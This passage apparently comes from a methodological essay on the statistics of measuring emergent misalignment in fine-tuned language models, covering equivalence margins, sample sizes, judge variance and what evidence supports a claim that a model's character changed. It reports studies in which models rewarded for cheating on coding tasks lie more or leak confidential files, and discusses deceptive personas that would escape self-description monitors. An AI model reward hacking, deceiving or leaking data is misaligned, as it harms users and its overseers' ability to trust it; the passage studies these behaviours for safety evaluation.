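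The evidence for early stopping is better for DeepSeek-V3.1. Its shift stayed near zero until step 8 in the first run and then grew sharply, and step 8 was also the latest safe checkpoint in the second run. This pattern is hard to explain by noise. In general, though, the step at which misalignment "emerges" depends on the number of sampled answers, because a gradual rise becomes detectable earlier with a larger sample. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared much earlier in training on medical advice than on code, and suggest that this is because the medical data are closer in subject to the test questions. If the medical shifts were larger, the tests would have detected them earlier even if both kinds of misalignment began at the same step.

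In their GPT-4o experiment, they lowered the learning rate because OpenAI's service doesn't provide checkpoints, and the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. They report the remaining gap, so readers can decide whether it is small enough.

### Testing that a shift is small

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof. The laboratory first fixes a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, and assumes that the true shift is at least that large unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin. Safety evaluations usually need only the test against a rise, because a fall in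 misaligned responses is not a safety concern.

The next table compares the two rules for a control with a true rate of 1% and a margin of one percentage point. The figures use the normal approximation, so the first row is rough.

| Answers per model | 3% checkpoint passes as "not significant" | 3% checkpoint passes the margin test | 1% checkpoint passes as "not significant" | 1% checkpoint passes the margin test |
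|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 770 | 20% | 0.1% | 95% | 63% |
| 3,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 95% | 99% |

With few answers, bad checkpoints pass the significance rule but good ones fail the margin test, so a laboratory that uses the margin test has a reason to collect more data.

To have an 80% chance of approving a checkpoint that is exactly as good as the control, the laboratory needs about 1,220 independent answers per model:

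$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\theta_A(1-\theta_A)+\theta_B(1-\theta_B)]}{(m-\delta)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $\delta$ is the true difference. If the checkpoint's true rate were 1.5%, still inside the margin, the required sample size would rise to about 6,100. Singh uses the same constants to plan two-sided tests of whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original. But at a true difference of zero, both one-sided tests have to pass, so 80% power requires 1.282 instead of 0.842. Singh's sample sizes would give about 60% power and would need to be nearly 40% larger to reach 80%.

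Published claims of equivalence rarely state a numerical margin in advance. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none stated one.

An equivalence margin should be based on the smallest difference that would change a decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how the software around a model affects its safety scores, uses a margin of two percentage points because the researchers thought that was the smallest difference that could affect a decision to deploy. It also reports results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. One set-up had a significant effect after Holm's correction (p = 0.017) and was also equivalent within two points, which is possible because an effect can be real but too small to matter. Two points would be too wide for a rare behaviour. A rise from 0.5% to 2.4% would be inside the margin, although the model would be misbehaving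 almost five times as often.

Choosing the margin after seeing the data weakens a claim of equivalence. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on a model's internal activity, the researchers adopted a seven-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after inspecting the main results. They label the analysis exploratory and use wider 98% intervals because they make five equivalence claims. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each null result would satisfy and treats it as a bound on the effect without claiming equivalence. If the bound is too large to be reassuring, the result counts as inconclusive. Researchers who didn't set a margin beforehand can still report such a bound.

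Searching for a safe checkpoint still creates a multiple-testing problem, because each test is another chance to approve a bad model. The laboratory can avoid a correction by testing checkpoints in a fixed order, from the earliest onward, and stopping when one fails. It can then approve a bad model only if the first bad checkpoint passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The laboratory can also claim that all 20 traits are unchanged without correcting for multiple tests, provided that every trait passes its own margin test. But if each unchanged trait had an 80% chance of passing and the tests were independent, all 20 would pass only about 1% of the time. An 80% chance that all 20 pass would require about 3,060 answers per model for each trait, with a control rate of 1% and a margin of one percentage point. To recommend stopping training at a particular step, the laboratory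 would also need to train new models to that step and test them with the same margin.

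## When the evidence supports saying that a model's character changed

The laboratory could cite the same 24 answers out of 800 to support either "our model sometimes gives misaligned answers" or "fine-tuning changed our model's character". One answer that a person has read and agrees is bad is enough to support the first claim, but the second needs much more evidence than 800 answers from one model can provide.

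### Five claims and what each one needs

| Claim | What the study must sample | Comparison | Informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned answer can occur | Answers to one question | The original model on that question | One answer that a person has checked; to blame fine-tuning, about 6 in 100 against none in 100 |
| This model gives more of them | Answers, and also questions if the claim goes beyond the list | The original model on the same questions | A paired interval for the difference that excludes zero |
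| The training recipe produces them | Training runs | As many runs of a matched control | A gap that is large compared with the spread between runs |
| The change is broad | Unrelated groups of questions and several behaviours | A matched control, without questions on the training subject | A rise in most groups that remains after dropping the worst one |
| The model has a different character | Questions, behaviours, settings and runs | Matched control, a model trained only to stop refusing, and a harmless but unusual dataset | Behaviours that rise together, and fall together when researchers remove the supposed cause |

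The figure in the first row comes from Fisher's exact test. If the original model gives no misaligned answers in 100, the two-sided p-value is 0.06 when the fine-tuned model gives five in 100 and 0.03 when it gives six. This assumes the laboratory chose the question beforehand. If it searched 48 questions and reported the worst, Bonferroni's correction raises the requirement to 11 in 100.

An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows why a claim about a training recipe needs several runs. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution that includes a preference for six kinds of cheese, then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks. After one run of the second stage, the model still chose a listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions, but after another run from the same starting point it did so only 46.4% of the time. Either run alone would have been misleading about whether the recipe erases this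 trait.

The laboratory can test whether the misalignment is broad by leaving out the worst question. In the paired example, where the misaligned answers were spread over seven questions, this lowers the average difference from 2.5 to 2.0 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.3. If the gender-roles question had produced all 24 misaligned answers, dropping it would leave none.

Another test is to count the affected groups of questions. Suppose the laboratory draws eight unrelated groups at random and finds a rise in seven. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of all such groups that fine-tuning affects starts at 47%, so this result doesn't quite show that fine-tuning affects most groups. A rise in 15 of 20 groups would show this, because the interval starts at 51%.

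Averages over behaviours can also hide a narrow change. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.079, but its deception shift was 0.425 and none of the shifts for the other seven behaviours exceeded 0.066. It is more accurate to say that this model became more deceptive than to say that its character changed.

### Behavioural, functional and causal evidence

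Gupta and colleagues sort evidence by the claims it supports. Behavioural evidence supports claims of the form "in this set-up, according to this judge, the behaviour occurs at this rate". Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably causes some harm, such as misleading users, in a plausible use of the model, and normally requires tests with people. Causal-mechanistic evidence supports an explanation of why the behaviour occurs, and requires researchers to intervene on the supposed cause and test other explanations.

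A study doesn't have to work through these levels in order, because it can identify the cause of a behaviour without showing that the behaviour causes harm. Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring, further research or a warning in a model's documentation. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use, and causal evidence suits safety arguments that must hold when conditions change.

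A misaligned-response rate is behavioural evidence, but "the model has acquired a malicious persona" is a causal claim, and Gupta and colleagues would treat it as unsupported without an intervention. A claim that the model's character changed falls between the two. If "character" means only general dispositions that show across unrelated prompts, a broad enough behavioural study can establish that they changed, but not that one persona inside the model caused all the changes.

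OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a "misaligned persona feature" controls emergent misalignment. Steering such features supports this claim because the researchers change the proposed cause and see the answers change. The share of the behaviour that an intervention removes also matters. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced five attention heads in their small Qwen model, the rate of misaligned responses fell by 16 percentage points to 22.9%, so those heads can be only part of the cause.

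An intervention should also leave unrelated abilities intact. Gupta and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues (2024), who removed one direction from several models' internal activity. The models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests barely changed. If the scores had collapsed, the direction could have been one the models needed for every task.

Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if the prompts and the bad content both lie outside the training subject and the change isn't a loss of ability. They flag models that become more misaligned while losing more than five points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift (0.565) but lost 6.7 points, so part of its shift may come from lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points but shifted by only 0.217, which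 suggests that lost ability doesn't produce a large shift on its own.

A finding of no change can also have more than one explanation. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001, but because of its unusual architecture, the adapter modified the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. The model's character may be robust, or the fine-tuning may have had little effect of any kind on the model.

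For rare behaviour, Gupta and colleagues' checklist recommends reporting the base rate, discussing statistical significance when there are only a few positive cases among many negatives, and considering methods for estimating small probabilities, such as the one by Jones and colleagues. This is good advice, but it doesn't cover how responses are grouped by question and training run. The laboratory could report 24 of 800 against 4 of 800 with a tiny p-value and satisfy this item even if every misaligned answer came from one question. It would help to also report how many questions and training runs the positive cases came from.

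The checklist also asks authors to write down two to five other explanations before they start. The laboratory's list might include weakened refusals, imitation of the training data's style and loss of ability. Each predicts different behavior. Weakened refusals, for example, should produce more help with harmful requests but no hostility in reply to a harmless question about boredom.

### What a single question can prove

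Commenters on Hao and Andrews's January 2026 post discussed which of these claims a single question can support. Jan Betley, who had raised the gender-roles example, thought one question was enough to show that emergent misalignment is real if the question is far from the training data and the answers don't merely copy the data's style. Zephy Roe agreed, but wanted papers to state when their evidence rests on one question, so that readers don't mistake a narrow effect for a broad one.

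Betley's argument works because it claims that an effect exists, and one counterexample disproves the hypothesis that narrow fine-tuning never affects unrelated answers. The statistical evidence can also be very strong. For 24 misaligned answers in 100 against none in 100, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 1 in 40 million. Even if the laboratory had picked the worst of 48 questions, the p-value corrected for that choice would be about 1 in 800,000.

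It can be hard to tell whether a question is unrelated to the training data. A question about gender roles is plainly far from insecure code. But when a model trained on bad medical advice tells a bored user to start a pyramid scheme, the answer may not be unrelated to its training, since both are bad advice. Even an effect outside the training subject doesn't establish a change of character. Fine-tuning could have altered what the model learned about gender and left its other opinions alone, and answers to a single question can't rule that out.

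Arithmetic supports Roe's worry. If a study asks eight questions equally often, one question can contribute at most 12.5 percentage points to the overall rate, so a single question could account for any overall rate up to 12.5%.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using a tiny adapter in one layer. The rates of misaligned responses were 9.5% after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. On the usual eight questions, the first rate could come from a single question with 76% misaligned answers, while the other two require misaligned answers on at least two questions. The overall rates therefore can't show whether the misalignment was broad or narrow.

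Betley and Roe therefore disagree about very little. The single question supports the claim in the first row of the table, while an aggregate rate seems to support the fourth row but does not. Publishing the eight separate rates would show readers which claim the data support.

### Whether harmful answers and self-description change together

If fine-tuning gives a model a new character, the change should show in more than its answers to a list of questions. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether models that behave badly also describe themselves as bad. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six narrow datasets and asked each model 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. A judge scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and answers scoring above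 3 counted as harmful.

They then asked the models about themselves. In one test, they gave each model descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked 150 times which it resembled more. In another, they had each model rate its own alignment in several formats and combined the ratings into a score from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The harm figures in the table are the share of questions on which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

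| Training data | Harmful, worst of ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models "coherent-persona" and the other three "inverted-persona". A monitor that relied on the choice between descriptions would not have flagged the security-advice model, which was the most harmful of the six by this measure.

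The split also appeared when the models had to identify their own answers. Each model saw its real answer next to an invented alternative and chose which it would be more likely to give. The finance model picked its real answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time when its answer was very harmful, but 97% of the time when it was harmless. Tests on Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar split.

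Making a model choose between two descriptions probably exaggerates the contrast, because the choice doesn't show how strongly the model leans either way. The inverted-persona models rated themselves at 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so their self-description had moved in the same direction as their behaviour, but not far enough to change which description they chose.

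Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the subject of the training data determines which pattern appears, but the source of the data could also explain it. All three coherent-persona datasets come from one earlier study and the other three come from two different studies, so the groups may differ in how the examples were written as well as in what they were about. Asking a model 150 times also shows only that its own choice is stable, not whether a second training run would lead to the same choice.

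These results count against a single malicious persona that governs everything the model says, but how strongly depends on how such a persona would describe itself. An openly malicious persona would identify with the misaligned description, while a deceptive one would choose the aligned description, as three of the models did. Because either choice could be taken as support for the theory, self-description can test it only if researchers say in advance which choice they expect.

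Weckauff and colleagues examined the models' internal activity. In each model, the direction of activity that tracked harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the direction that tracked self-assessment, which suggests that the two behaviours can change separately. They call this analysis preliminary. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles too. A better test would be to push the activity along one direction and see whether the behaviour tracked by the other changed.

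The traits that Khursheed and colleagues trained into gpt-oss-20b also changed by different amounts. After they rewarded the model for breaking its constitution's rules, its preference for American companies often faded, while its taste in cheese mostly survived. Harmful actions increased in a test where the model acts as an office agent and can leak confidential documents, but not after ordinary coding training, so the bad reward was responsible. The cause was less clear for lying, which in one model rose from 18.6% to 29.4% after rewarded cheating but also rose to 25.2% after ordinary coding training. Saying that a model's character changed would not distinguish a trait that the reward altered from one that almost any further training might have altered.

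### A few grave answers or many mild ones

In the same discussion, Betley asked which model is more misaligned, one that often gives very stupid, very bad and barely coherent answers or one that rarely gives clever, malicious answers. The first model has the higher misaligned-response rate, because the rate counts every answer below the cutoff equally.

Suppose the laboratory's model gives 24 rude answers in 800, and a rival model gives two in 800 that could kill someone. The rates are 3% and 0.25%. The rival is worse if one potentially lethal answer does more than 12 times as much harm as one rude answer, which most people would accept. Statistical methods can't determine how much more harmful one kind of answer is than the other, and a combined score would hide that judgment. The laboratory should report the two kinds separately.

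Reporting the grave answers separately makes them harder to analyse, because there are so few. The Wilson interval for two in 800 is 0.07% to 0.9%. If the original model gave none in 800, the difference isn't close to significant. At this rate, the laboratory would need about 3,200 answers to have an 80% chance of seeing at least six grave ones. But it can read the two grave answers in a minute, and a clear instruction to take an overdose is worth acting on even if the difference isn't significant.

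Khursheed and colleagues define egregious and subtle misalignment separately in their instructions to the judge. The egregious rate stayed at or below 0.5% after every kind of training they tried. With eight questions and 25 answers to each, 0.5% is one answer in 200, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 2.8%. Egregious answers to these questions were therefore uncommon, but the trainings that rewarded rule-breaking still made harmful actions more common in the office-agent test. A model may answer a question about boredom normally and still forward confidential files when it has the tools to do so.

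Taking the worst of ten answers to each question, as Weckauff and colleagues did, raises the share of harmful results for every model. If every question had a 3% chance of a misaligned answer, the worst of ten would be misaligned on $1 - 0.97^{10} = 26\%$ of questions. If the gender-roles question had a 24% chance and the other seven had none, the average would still be 3%, but the worst-of-ten figure would be 12%. The figure therefore depends on how bad answers are spread across questions as well as how common they are. This measure suits situations where one bad answer is enough to cause harm, such as when a user keeps asking until the model agrees to help.

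### Whether 1% or 5% can serve as a threshold

A fixed threshold has advantages. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a rule, and choosing the rule before the test prevents the company from explaining away a bad result. A threshold such as "below 1%" is also easy to understand, and it lets people act before anyone knows what caused the problem. Gupta and colleagues take this last point seriously, noting that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent.

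The same limit means different things in different studies because the measured rate depends on the judge and the scoring method. Under a 5% limit, Gupta and colleagues' two models trained on harmless data would both pass on GPT-4o mini's most likely scores, only the scatological model would pass on its weighted scores, and both would fail with GPT-5 mini as the judge, although the answers are the same each time. With a 1% limit, a judge that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless answers, like the one Liu and colleagues audited, would on average put a model that gave only harmless answers just over the limit.

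The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of judge. A critic of the original study pointed out that on the study's 48 pre-registered questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, and the model trained only to accept harmful requests did so 5.2% of the time. Both rates are above 5%, so exceeding a 5% limit would not show that training on insecure code had any effect beyond what a loss of refusals could produce.

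A universal limit also doesn't account for consequences. A hundred bad answers a day are far too many if they recommend overdoses, but trivial if they are slightly curt. Gupta and colleagues make the related point that how strong the evidence has to be depends on what the finding will be used for, and partly on how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed problem.

Those costs can be turned into a rule for action. Let $P$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has become dangerous. Delaying its release is the cheaper choice when

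$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as needlessly retraining a safe one, the laboratory should delay once $P$ exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. This threshold applies to the probability that the model is dangerous, not to the misaligned-response rate or a p-value. The laboratory can therefore act on evidence that is much too weak to support a published claim that the model's character changed. Gupta and colleagues likewise separate caution in deciding what to do under uncertainty from rigour in describing that uncertainty.

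A threshold is easier to defend if it applies to one test procedure and comes from the controls. Suppose the laboratory trains five control models on harmless data, puts the usual eight questions to each, and counts 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 misaligned answers out of 800. On the log-odds scale, the average is −4.67 and the standard deviation is 0.44. The limit that a sixth control run would exceed only one time in 20 is

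$$-4.67 + 2.13 \times 0.44 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} = -3.64, \quad \text{or a rate of about } 2.6\%.$$

The factor 2.13 comes from Student's t distribution for five runs, and the square root accounts for both the new run's own variation and the uncertainty in the average. The laboratory's 3% is just over the limit, so its model is unlike most that harmless fine-tuning would produce. If the controls had varied twice as much, the limit would have been about 6.8%, and 3% would have been well below it.

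This limit is valid only for these eight questions, this judge and these cutoffs, and the laboratory has to set it before testing the suspect model. Answers that could kill someone need their own, much lower limit, which may be too low to check by plain sampling.
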